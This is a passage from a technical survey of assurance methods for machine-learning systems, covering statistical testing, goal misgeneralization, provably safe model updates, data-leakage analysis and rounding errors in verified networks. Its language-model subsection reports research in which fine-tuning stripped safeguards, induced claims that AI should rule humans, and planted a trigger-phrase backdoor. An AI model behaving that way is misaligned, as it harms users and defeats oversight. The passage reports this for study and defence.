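The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The developers therefore need about 3/*p* trials without a failure. The last column below assumes that the robot meets one new pedestrian every minute, day and night.

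| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A fleet of a thousand robots would still need almost six years for the last row. If one trial fails, the number required rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, or 4,700 trials for a rate of one in a thousand. Developers cannot avoid this by fixing the fault and repeating the same trials. They have now adapted the detector to those trials, so the new version needs fresh ones.

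The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. At ten frames a second, 3,000 frames are only five minutes of video, which might show 20 different pedestrians. If the detector tends to find or miss a person in every frame where that person appears, the developers have closer to 20 trials than 3,000. Twenty successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 14 per cent.

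The trials must also represent the conditions of use. Suppose all 3,000 pedestrians in the trials appear in dry weather, but 5 per cent of those the robot meets in use will be in snow. The test shows that the detector misses fewer than one in a thousand in dry weather but provides no evidence about snow. If it misses everyone in snow, its overall failure rate is at least 5 per cent, 50 times the limit it seemed to satisfy.

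A representative sample can still include too few people from a small group to show that the system works for them. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, 3,000 trials include about six wheelchair users. Success with all six only rules out failure rates above 39 per cent for that group. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand for wheelchair users, developers need about 3,000 trials with them alone.

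Salay and Czarnecki recommend including more examples of high-risk inputs in a data set than would occur naturally. This gives better evidence about those inputs, but the failure rate on the data set no longer estimates the failure rate in use. Developers can correct for this by calculating a separate failure rate for each condition and weighting it by how often the condition occurs, but they then need evidence for those frequencies, which may change. The National Academies propose dividing each task into scenarios, estimating how severe the harm in each could be, and requiring the risk to stay acceptable over a range of possible frequencies.

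The claim also covers only what the developers counted as a failure. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) develops a probabilistic safety argument for classification alone. The argument does not cover whether the component locates an object correctly, detects it in time, and tracks it as it moves. A robot could pass a classification test by recognising a pedestrian, but still hit her because it placed her two metres too far to the left.

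### Goal misgeneralization

A model can also learn the wrong function from correct feedback. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) studies cases where a trained model remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. A "goal" here is a task that the model's behaviour is consistent with, whether or not anything inside the model represents it. The problem can arise when two goals lead to equally good behaviour during training, so the feedback doesn't determine which one the model learns.

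In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simple grid game. An agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing, but a shield and a monster destroyed each other on contact. The best strategy was to collect shields until the monsters were gone, and then collect apples.

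Shah and colleagues trained one agent only on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it on games of 200 steps. By step 25 it had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on games of 200 steps collected more apples and fewer shields. The scoring was correct, and both agents had earned points for apples during training. But "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" had worked almost equally well for the first 25 steps.

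Statistical testing on more 25-step games would not have revealed this, because even three thousand good results would support claims only about short games. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games, because its training included situations without monsters. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training for this reason, but acknowledge that developers may not anticipate every variation that matters.

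Shah and colleagues designed the game, like many of their examples, to produce goal misgeneralization, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Another case came from an agent that other researchers had built. During training, it learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a bot that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with one that chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. It kept following the bot even though its input included the negative rewards it received.

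Later work changed what training optimises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training for the smallest worst-case *regret*. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in an environment and the reward the agent gets. Suppose only one environment in a thousand distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one, and an agent with the wrong goal scores 0 there and 1 everywhere else. Its average reward is 0.999, so training for the average does little to correct it, but its worst-case regret is 1, the largest possible.

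The paper shows mathematically that goal misgeneralization can occur when training comes close to the best average reward, but not when it comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, training on randomly varied environments led to goal misgeneralization. Methods based on regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. They also need training environments that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, because otherwise an agent with the wrong goal can have no regret in any of them.

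## Showing that training and later updates keep the system safe

All the evidence so far concerns one finished network, but developers rarely leave a network alone. The robot's pedestrian detector will need retraining for snow, for a new camera, or because someone reported a mistake. Without further evidence, each retraining means verifying the network again from the start. G3, predictable and repeatable behaviour during learning, combines three claims that need different evidence:

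- *Preservation*: a stated property holds after every update. For example, no version of the robot's speed network ever outputs more than 6 km/h.
- *Retention*: an update does not lose earlier correct answers. For example, learning from snow images does not make the detector miss people in wheelchairs.
- *Predictability*: before training starts, developers can bound the result of every training run within stated limits. For example, no ten wrong labels in the snow data could make the detector miss a particular pedestrian.

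A network can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. For example, if an update makes the robot stand still all the time, the robot stays within the speed limit, but the network now gets most of the speeds wrong that it used to get right.

In 2021, Urban and Miné knew of no work on G3. Researchers have since published proof methods for each of the three claims, but the proofs cover only small models, or larger models in which training is allowed to change only some of the layers.

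### Kurd and Kelly's constrained network

Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, describe a network that learns only within the kind of safety constraints they had suggested in 2003. Urban and Miné's later account of training methods does not mention this work. A self-organising map is a network that spreads its units over the training data so that neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. In the fuzzy version, each unit is a rule that a person can read. Each rule applies to a degree between 0 and 1, and the network's output is the average of the rules' outputs, weighted by those degrees.

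Suppose one rule in an engine controller sets the fuel flow to 80 when the shaft speed is low, and another sets it to 40 when the speed is high. At a speed that counts as half low and half high, the output is 60. If limits from the hazard analysis keep the first rule's output between 75 and 85 during training, and the second's between 35 and 45, the output at that speed stays between 55 and 65, whatever the training data contain.

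This argument supports preservation, because the limits hold after every update, and a form of retention, because no answer can move by more than 5. It assumes that training does not change what counts as low or high. If those definitions can also change freely, the developers can only say that the output stays between 35 and 85, so they need to constrain the definitions too.

Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied the network to an aircraft engine in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*. Engines wear with use, and a controller that adapts to the wear can save money compared with a conventional one. Their results come from a simulated engine, so they are evidence that the approach can work, but not that it is safe on a real aircraft.

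The constraints limit what the network can learn. If a badly worn engine needs a fuel flow of 90 at low speed, the network in the example cannot provide it, and engineers must repeat the hazard analysis before they can raise the limit. They must also justify a limit for every rule. With three fuzzy categories for each of five inputs, a complete set has 243 rules, which a team could review. An image of 28 by 28 pixels would need about 10³⁷⁴ rules. A self-organising map can use fewer rules by placing them only where there are data, but that does not make rules about single pixels readable.

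*Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) treats interpretable knowledge as a characteristic of networks suitable for safety-critical work. That excludes most of the networks developers now want to use, including the pedestrian detector.

### Building the constraint into an ordinary network

Francobaldi and Lombardi keep the large, uninterpretable part of the network and constrain only what comes after it. They add a step before the output layer that keeps each internal value between a lower and an upper bound. The output layer receives only values inside these bounds, whatever the earlier layers compute, so a verification tool can ignore those layers.

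Suppose the robot's network computes its speed as 2*z* + 1, where *z* is an internal value that the added step keeps between 0 and 2.5, so the speed is at most 6 km/h. If an update changes the formula to 2.4*z* + 1, the maximum rises to 7 km/h. The training algorithm detects this violation and moves the output weights to the nearest values that satisfy the 6 km/h limit, giving about 2.055*z* + 0.862.

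Fixed bounds achieve no more than a simple output limiter. But the bounds can depend on the input, and training can adjust them. For example, the upper bound could fall as the robot approaches an obstacle, so that the network keeps to a lower speed limit there. If the bounds and the property are both linear, checking the property takes polynomial time, while checking it for an unrestricted network is NP-hard.

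The method preserves the property only in versions that pass a final check. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm attempts one correction, which may not be enough. When training ends, it keeps searching for violations and correcting them until it finds none or reaches a set limit on attempts. If it reaches the limit, the property may not hold. Developers who retrain such a network therefore have to confirm that this last stage succeeded before they release the new version. A network that learns while the robot is moving would need the full correction before each new set of weights takes effect.

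A failed check is also inconclusive, because the bounds may include internal values that the earlier layers never produce. Francobaldi and Lombardi report that their method is slightly less accurate than one that corrects the training data and the finished model's outputs. They leave rounding errors to future work. Their method does not address retention, since an update could change every answer as long as the new ones stay within the limits.

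### Keeping the weights inside a safe region

Another way to constrain updates is to work out in advance which weights are acceptable. Take a model with a single weight, *f*(*x*) = *wx*, currently with *w* = 1. If its output for *x* = 1 must stay below 1.6, the developers can cap *w* at 1.59. If a training update would raise *w* to 1.7, their program sets it to 1.59 instead.

A real network has many weights, so the region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each. A tool checks the box by tracking ranges, as in the first section, but with the inputs fixed and the weights varying. If the worst result in the box is acceptable, the tool tests a larger box. Once it has a final box, developers can train with any data and any algorithm without verifying the property again, as long as they move any weight that leaves the box back to the limit it crossed.

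#### A guarantee for every dangerous situation

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses such a box for agents that learn by trial and error. In one test, an agent crosses a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. It then trains on a second lake with holes in different places. The developers list every position next to a hole in the first lake and mark the moves that lead into the hole. The updated agent must never choose a marked move in the first lake.

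The agent's network assigns a probability to each move, and the agent makes the most probable one. Tools handle probabilities more easily than a choice between moves, so the method uses a stricter condition on the probabilities. If three moves are safe and one isn't, the three safe moves must have a combined probability above 0.75. At least one of them then has more than 0.25, while the unsafe move has less, so the agent cannot choose it. A lower combined probability is inconclusive, since a safe move might still be the most probable.

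Anisimov and colleagues compared their method with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training on the second lake | Positions near holes handled safely, first lake | Attempts without a fall, first lake | Success, second lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
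| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After unrestricted training, the agent still acted safely in 88 per cent of the dangerous positions, but nine in ten attempts ended in a hole because one unsafe action along the route is enough to cause a fall. A safety case that reported only the first figure would greatly understate the danger. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) did better, but it cannot guarantee safety because a strong enough reward on the new task outweighs its penalty.

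SafeAdapt preserves safety on the earlier task but does not necessarily preserve full performance. After the update, the agent never fell into a hole in the first lake, but it reached the goal there only 90 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent. The proof covers only the first lake, so it does not rule out falls in the second, although the agent had learned to avoid the holes there in these tests.

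The method needs a finite list of situations, a known set of unsafe moves in each, and a starting agent that is already safe with some margin. The largest lake had eight by eight squares, and there the agent did slightly worse on the new task. The robot's camera can produce far too many images to list. If the robot instead chose its speed based on a few hundred combinations of distance and current speed, developers could list them all.

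#### A guarantee for average accuracy

SafeAdapt builds on *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), which computes boxes of weights that keep a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. InterContiNet, a method from 2022, also kept weights within intervals, but often left the network very little room to learn.

A minimum accuracy is weaker than the retention that Kurd and Kelly asked for. Suppose a detector is right on 950 of 1,000 test images, and the box guarantees at least 90 per cent accuracy after any update. The new version may then be wrong on 100 images, all of which the old version could have got right. If those images all show people in wheelchairs, the update has created a hazard without breaking the guarantee. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring a minimum accuracy for each group, or a right answer for each image on a list, but every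 extra requirement makes the box smaller.

The guarantee about accuracy in use also depends on the sample of old data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a standard statistical bound to correct for the sample's size. To guarantee 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence, the worst accuracy in the box must be at least 93.9 per cent on a sample of 1,000 images, or 91.2 per cent on a sample of 10,000. The calculation is valid only if the images are a random sample from the old task and the developers did not also use them to choose the box.

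In one experiment, a network with two small convolutional layers learned handwritten digits two at a time. In the hardest version, it had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far. After the second pair, its accuracy on the new task was only 20 per cent, because the box left too little room for learning. Freezing 5 per cent of the weights while computing the box raised this to 39 per cent. With a sample of the next task's data, the developers could choose much better which weights to freeze, and freezing 82.5 per cent of the weights raised accuracy to 73 per cent. These figures are averages over 15 runs, and results varied widely between runs. The experiment suggests that the method works best when developers know roughly what the next update will be for.

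For ResNet18, a larger image network, the researchers trained all the weights on the first task but only the last layer on later tasks, because range tracking becomes less precise with each layer. A small range of weights in an early layer becomes a wide range of outputs, so the tool allows hardly any change to the early layers. Each new task also adds its own box, and the weights must stay inside all the boxes at once.

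The same researchers applied the method to text. They used existing language models to turn each message into a list of numbers, and trained a single layer on those numbers to recognise hate speech. They then updated that layer on five other collections of messages while guaranteeing a minimum accuracy on the original collection. The update sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new messages. The language models were not changed, so these results do not show that a language model itself can be updated safely.

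*In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes that a language model keep learning while its released file stays the same, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact file and go out of date when it changes. The paper breaks its argument into eight steps. One is a proof that training cannot leave the set of weights for which the file stays the same, six rest on measurements, and one remains open. The unchanged file makes it easier to trace which version the evidence refers to. But the learning is meant to change some answers, and a review of the old answers doesn't cover the new ones.

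### Carrying bounds through training

The methods above restrict what training may do. To show predictability, developers leave the training algorithm as it is and calculate every result it could produce. The model with one weight is again enough to show how. It starts at *w* = 1 and trains on one example, *x* = 1, whose label *y* is uncertain: at each step it may lie anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2. The loss is the squared error, (*w* − *y*)², and the learning rate is 0.1. Each training step then replaces *w* with

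*w* − 0.1 × 2(*w* − *y*) = *w* − 0.2(*w* − *y*)

In the first step, *w* is exactly 1, so the new weight lies between 1 − 0.2(1 − 1.8) = 1.16 and 1 − 0.2(1 − 2.2) = 1.24. In the second step, a tool that uses interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of *w* as separate numbers. For the lower limit, it uses 1.16 for the first *w* and 1.24 for the second, although a single weight cannot have both values, and gets 1.16 − 0.2(1.24 − 1.8) = 1.272.

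The formula simplifies to 0.8*w* + 0.2*y*, where *w* appears only once, and this version gives the exact range.

| After step | Range from interval arithmetic | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1.16, 1.24] | [1.16, 1.24] |
| 2 | [1.272, 1.448] | [1.288, 1.432] |
| 3 | [1.342, 1.634] | [1.390, 1.586] |

Suppose *w* must stay below 1.6 after three steps. It does, whatever the labels are, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this because it gives an upper bound of 1.634. This is the same kind of false alarm as in the first section.

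The error also accumulates over the steps. After 20 steps, the exact range is 0.395 wide and has almost stopped growing, while the interval range is 14.9 wide and grows by at least a fifth with every step. Real training often takes thousands of steps, so simple intervals can become useless long before it ends.

#### Abstract Gradient Training

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, apply this idea to neural networks. Their work extends *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, the 2024 paper mentioned in the second section. Developers first state how the training data may differ from the data they have: a number of examples may change slightly, disappear, or be replaced by others. At each training step, the tool does the following:

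1. For each example in the batch, it bounds the gradient over all the weights that training could have reached by then.
2. It bounds how much the gradient could differ if the example had changed.
3. It adds up the batch, assuming that the changes fall on the examples where they do most damage.
4. It updates the range of each weight.

The final ranges contain every network that training could have produced. The developers can then check whether all of those networks give the same answer for a particular input. If they do, no permitted change to the data could have altered that answer, though it can still be wrong, as with local robustness.

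The third step causes much of the imprecision. The examples that could do the most damage usually differ from weight to weight, but the interval version uses the worst case for every weight at once. An exact solver avoids this by treating the whole training run as one large set of equations.

Sosnin and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model with ten weights and 128 training examples, one of which might have the wrong label. The table gives the combined width of the ten ranges after training, so smaller is better.

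| Method | Combined width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear approximation, whole run | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact equations, one training step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact equations, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact equations, whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

For this problem, developers could train 128 models, each with a different label changed. Sosnin and colleagues did so and found that the solver's limits were exact. For every weight, one wrong label led to the highest value and another to the lowest. Ten wrong labels among 3,000 examples would allow about 10²⁸ combinations, too many to train a model for each. But the solver's equations also grow with the number of neurons, examples and steps, and the larger experiments use only intervals.

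In one of these, Sosnin and colleagues updated a retinal-scan network with scans of a disease it had not seen before. The network had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, and the update could change only its last layer. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. As long as fewer than about 600 labels per batch could be wrong, the guaranteed accuracy after the update was higher than the accuracy before. A developer could use such a result to decide how carefully to check the labels.

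Another experiment updated a network that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. It kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained the dense layers, of 100, 50 and 10 units, on a video with difficult lighting. The guaranteed bound on the network's error rose quickly as the permitted error in each label grew.

On handwritten digits, a different approach gave stronger guarantees in every test. It trains 3,000 networks on separate parts of the data and combines their answers by vote, so each wrong label can affect only one vote. If the winning answer leads by 101 votes, 50 wrong labels cannot change it. Training these networks took about 20 hours, while the interval method needed a few seconds. The finished product must also run all 3,000 networks, which may be too slow for a robot.

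Tobias Lorenz and colleagues published related methods in 2024, including FullCert, which carries interval bounds through training and then inference. According to Sosnin and colleagues, these methods assume that every training example may change slightly, and the exact version handles one training step at a time. The methods do not cover cases where a few examples change completely, such as mislabelled images from a careless supplier.

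All the guarantees from Abstract Gradient Training assume that the starting weights, the order of examples and settings such as the learning rate stay the same, so they do not cover differences between runs that start from different random weights. Sosnin and colleagues say that these assumptions can be relaxed, but that doing so requires more computation and gives wider bounds. Developers who rely on such a proof should therefore fix the random choices before training and record them. The proof then covers uncertainty about the data, which is only part of what G3 means by "predictable".

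### Checking each new version

Developers can also train a network without constraints and verify the result before anyone uses it. For small networks, this is often the simplest way to show that updates preserve safety. The best tools check each ACAS Xu property in under two minutes, so verifying every new version of such a network would take little time. If a version fails, the developers keep the old one. This approach requires no special training algorithm, but it cannot work for a system that must learn and act without pausing, and it only works for properties that tools can prove.

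Developers can easily check retention on a fixed list of inputs by running the new version on all of them. They should compare individual answers, not just totals, because a rise from 9,500 to 9,700 right answers out of 10,000 could consist of 300 gains and 100 losses.

For inputs that are not on the list, the comparison provides only statistical evidence. If the updated version correctly answers all of 3,000 independent examples that the old version got right, the rule from the previous section puts the rate at which the update breaks correct answers below about one in 1,000. As with other statistical tests, each new version needs fresh examples.

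What remains to be checked after an update depends on the method the developers used.

| Method | Claim it serves | What developers must still check |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fuzzy map | Preservation, and retention within a margin | That the limits are still right for the system |
| Constraints in the architecture | Preservation | That the final correction succeeded |
| SafeAdapt | Preservation | Safety in the new environment |
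| Provably safe model updates | Retention on average | Losses in individual answers, and accuracy on the new task |
| Abstract Gradient Training and FullCert | Predictability | That the data and the training run matched the assumptions |
| Verifying each version | Preservation, or retention for a list | Every property again |

The safety case has to be updated when the network changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for this. Each goal in the safety case is linked to the models and results that support it, and has an estimate of the effort needed to renew its evidence. After a change, engineers follow the links, classify each goal as valid, invalid or uncertain, and renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain goals. They start with the goals that matter most for safety or take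 the least effort to renew. A monitor can also reopen a goal during operation, for example if confidence in it falls below 95 per cent.

If engineers changed the weights of the robot's detector, the evidence about the brakes would still be valid. But engineers usually cannot tell which of the detector's outputs such a change will affect, so all the evidence about the detector becomes uncertain unless they have a proof that limits the effect. The methods in this section could therefore save a great deal of work. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has outlined rules that require developers to show in advance that planned updates to medical devices are safe.

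So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their process that comes before deployment. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops when it rises further. When the results of one verification tool change, a program redraws the corresponding part of the safety case, but engineers must link the results of the other tool by hand. They verify the robot's control logic, and the example contains no neural network, so it shows how to keep a safety case up to date but not how to obtain new evidence about a learned component.

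### Language models

A new version is hardest to check when nobody knows where to look for changes. Developers often adapt a language model to a narrow task by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a small set of examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards, sometimes even when the users had no harmful intent.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning can also introduce harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of the model's answers were then harmful or hostile to humans, including claims that AI should rule over people. The original model gave no such answers. The rate would probably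 be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers had picked ones that showed the effect.

The effect depended on the requests in the training data as well as the answers. It disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A developer who inspected only the code in the two datasets could not have predicted which one was dangerous.

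In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a certain trigger phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present but otherwise seemed normal. Tests without the trigger would not have revealed the problem, no matter how many questions they included.

These results are failures of retention, since the model had previously answered the same questions acceptably. None of the proof methods above could have ruled them out. Proving that a box of weights is safe takes a requirement that a tool can check, and nobody can write "gives no harmful advice" as such a requirement on a model's outputs. Bounds through training would have to cover billions of weights, while the published examples train only small networks or a few layers. A developer can compare the old and new versions on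 a wide range of questions, including many unrelated to the new task, but this supports claims only about questions like those tested.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes applying the safety case to the training of the most capable models. Developers would have to show that both the training itself and the finished model are acceptably safe. The proposal is not a proof method, so a safety case can be no stronger than the tests, monitoring and proofs behind it.

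To support G3, such a safety case would need to specify which behaviours must survive training, how developers check for them at each stage, and what they do when a check fails. It would also need evidence that the checks can detect harmful changes outside the area the training was meant to affect. Developers could test this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on data already known to cause harmful behaviour, such as the insecure code, and running the checks on it. If the checks miss the resulting change, passing them is weak evidence that training has not harmed the real model.

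## Checking data preparation and the deployed code

All the proofs so far start from training data that has already been prepared, and most treat the network as exact equations. The programs that prepare the data can also introduce mistakes before training, and rounding can introduce them afterwards, when a computer evaluates the equations. Kurd and Kelly don't mention either problem in their goals, but Urban and Miné list both among the open directions.

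### Mistakes that leave a plausible result

Urban and Miné call data preparation programs the most fragile software in the pipeline. These programs rely heavily on unstated assumptions about the data, and developers often treat them as throwaway code that needs little testing. A wrong result that looks reasonable is worse than a crash, because a crash would at least alert somebody.

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which was widely cited in political debates about public debt. Other economists later found several flaws, including a programming error that had left out five of the 44 countries in the data set, according to a thesis summary by Rui Ferreira. The result was still believable, so nobody had reason to look for the error from the output alone.

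*An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage* (Urban and Müller, 2018) presents a way to find such errors by static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. In one example, a program is meant to pass a student if fewer than half of the student's grades are below 4. Python numbers list items from 0, but the programmer starts counting at 1, so the program skips the first grade. A student with grades of 3, 3 and 6 has failed two of three exams and should not pass, but the program counts only one failure and passes the student.

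The analysis works backwards from the result to the inputs, marking everything the program uses to compute the result, including the conditions that decide which lines run. It never marks the first grade, so the tool reports that grade as unused.

For programs that terminate, such a report is always correct, because the analysis over-approximates the data a program may use. But for the same reason, the analysis can miss unused data. A safety case would need a guarantee that the program did use all its data, which Urban and Müller leave to future work. Their prototype, Lyra, also accepts only a limited part of Python.

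Even a proof that the program uses an input would show little if the input hardly affects the result. A program that read every snow image but gave the images almost no weight would still pass such a check. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) point out that earlier formal methods establish only whether a program uses an input, and they propose a way to measure how much each input affects the result.

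### Leakage between training and test data

Data leakage occurs when information from outside the training data, usually from the test data, influences training. The model then scores too high in testing and performs worse in use. *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, 2025) links leakage to flawed risk predictions in child welfare and healthcare, and cites Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 work, among others, as evidence that the problem is pervasive.

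A common cause is *normalisation*, which rescales measurements to a standard range before training. One method maps them to values between 0 and 1:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Suppose the delivery robot's developers have four distance readings of 2, 4, 6 and 10 metres. They use the first two for training and the last two for testing.

| Order of steps | Training values | Test values |
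|---|---|---|
| Scale all four readings, then split them | 0 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Split them, then scale with the training minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 2 and 4 |

If the developers scale first, the training values depend on the test readings. If the last reading had been 18 metres instead of 10, the second training value would have been 0.125 instead of 0.25. Scaling first also hides the fact that the test distances lie far outside the range the network trained on. Scaling by the training range alone shows this by giving test values of 2 and 4, but joint scaling puts every value between 0 and 1.

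This mistake may have little effect when there are thousands of readings, but training examples that also appear in the test set can distort the results more. Suppose a detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test images, but half of them were also in its training set. If all 3,000 had been new to the detector, the result would put its failure rate below one in 1,000, but the 1,500 new images only put it below one in 500.

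Urban and colleagues define a program as free of leakage if changing one row of the input can affect the training data or the test data, but never both. Read literally, this also forbids the second method in the table, where a different training reading would change the scaled test values. But that dependence does not leak test data into training, and the finished robot has to scale new readings in the same way. Their example of a program without leakage scales each set separately.

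The tool follows every table through the program and records which file, columns and range of rows its data came from. It also flags a table when an operation mixes values from different rows, for example by averaging, rescaling or filling gaps. If the training and test tables come from the same file, their rows must not overlap and neither table may be flagged. When developers rescale the data before splitting it, both tables inherit the flag and the tool raises an alarm.

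Urban and colleagues tested the tool on 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. A notebook divides a program into cells that the user can run in any order, so the researchers analysed 7,378 possible executions. Four data scientists at Microsoft then judged whether each alarm was real.

| Analysis | Leaks from mixing rows before the split | Leaks from shared rows | False alarms |
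|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| New version | 10 | 15 | 2 |

The 25 leaks occurred in at most 16 notebooks, less than 1 per cent of the total. The tool raised only two false alarms, which makes it practical for everyday use. But the data scientists reviewed only the alarms, so the test does not show how many leaks the tool missed. The underlying method is sound, but the implementation covers only part of Python and relies on a list of functions known to mix rows, so a notebook that raises no alarm could still contain a leak.

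Urban and colleagues leave two other kinds of leakage to later work. In *target leakage*, an input reveals the answer. For example, a model that predicts a diagnosis might receive a record of a drug that doctors prescribe only after making that diagnosis. In *group leakage*, related examples, such as two video frames of the same pedestrian, appear in both the training and test data.

Developers can also leak information by using a test set repeatedly. If they compare 20 versions of a detector on the same test images and keep the best, its score is partly due to luck. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025), a static analysis tool by Yang and colleagues checks for both repeated test use and overlapping data.

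### Provenance and duplicated data

*Provenance* is the record of where data came from and what happened to them. If the robot's developers learn that one supplier labelled cyclists as background, they need to find all of that supplier's images and every model trained on them. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) notes that researchers have extensively studied provenance tracking for data science code. Urban and Miné want verification methods that guarantee traceability, especially when developers combine data from several sources.

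The leakage analysis provides part of this, because it computes a set of source rows that contains every row a table may depend on. It can trace a training table back to a file, but not to the person who labelled the images in that file.

Duplicates are harder to find because the analysis ignores the contents of the rows. If the same photograph appears in rows 10 and 900, the tool treats the copies as unrelated and raises no alarm when a split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. Developers can detect exact copies by comparing the files. To detect near-copies, such as a cropped photograph or the next frame of a video, they need a similarity measure and a threshold, which can cause both false alarms and misses. Urban and Müller named accidental duplication as a topic for future work in 2018, and Urban and Miné were still asking for methods to detect it in 2021.

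### Why a proof can fail on the machine

Computers usually do a network's calculations in *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after each operation. Single precision uses 32 bits per number and double precision uses 64. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give simple sums that come out differently depending on the precision or on the order of the steps:

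- 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.
- In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

In the sums that give 0, the computer cannot represent the large number plus one, so it rounds the one away. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and a graphics processor splits this work among many units that may finish in a different order each time. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input.

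*Quantisation* usually changes a network more. Developers round its weights, and often the values it computes, to a coarser set of numbers so that it runs faster on a small computer. For the small network from the first section, a solver proved that *k* never exceeds 2.3. The next table shows how rounding all the weights and constants affects this claim. The largest *k* occurs when *a* and *b* are both 0.

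| Weights and constants rounded to | Largest *k* | Is *k* always at most 2.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | 1.21 × 1.88 = 2.27 | Yes |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 1.2 × 1.9 = 2.28 | Yes |
| Multiples of 0.25 | 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 | No |

Single-precision rounding could not make this claim false, because its errors here are less than 0.00001 and the limit leaves a margin of more than 0.02. Coarse quantisation can make it false, so developers should quantise the network first and verify the version they will release.

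Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, warn that moving a network to hardware with lower precision can invalidate its guarantees, but they propose quantisation as a remedy. If every weight and every neuron's output is a multiple of a fixed step, and the steps are large enough, the computer can round away its errors and get exactly the result that the verifier assumed. In 2020 they found that researchers had studied training and verification much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

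### Verified networks that still fail

Jia and Rinard tested whether rounding errors can invalidate the results of a real verifier. They trained two small image networks and used the complete verifier MIPVerify to prove local robustness. They then ran the networks with five standard implementations of the same calculation, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. In 82 of 320 cases, with 32 images per network, they found an altered image within the verified radius that changed the network's answer, although MIPVerify's results had ruled this out.

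All five implementations failed at least eight times. The worst, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. Jia and Rinard chose images that the verifier could only just prove robust, so these figures do not estimate how often the implementations would fail on ordinary images. But the verifier's result was meant to hold for every allowed change, so one failure is enough to disprove it.

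Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete tool, on the handwritten digits. It could not prove robustness for any of the edge cases, so it gave no false proofs for them. Over-approximation leaves a margin that can cover small errors, but nobody had shown that the margin was always large enough. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN also gave a false proof. They warn against verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999 as a precaution, because the verifier's error may be larger than the difference.

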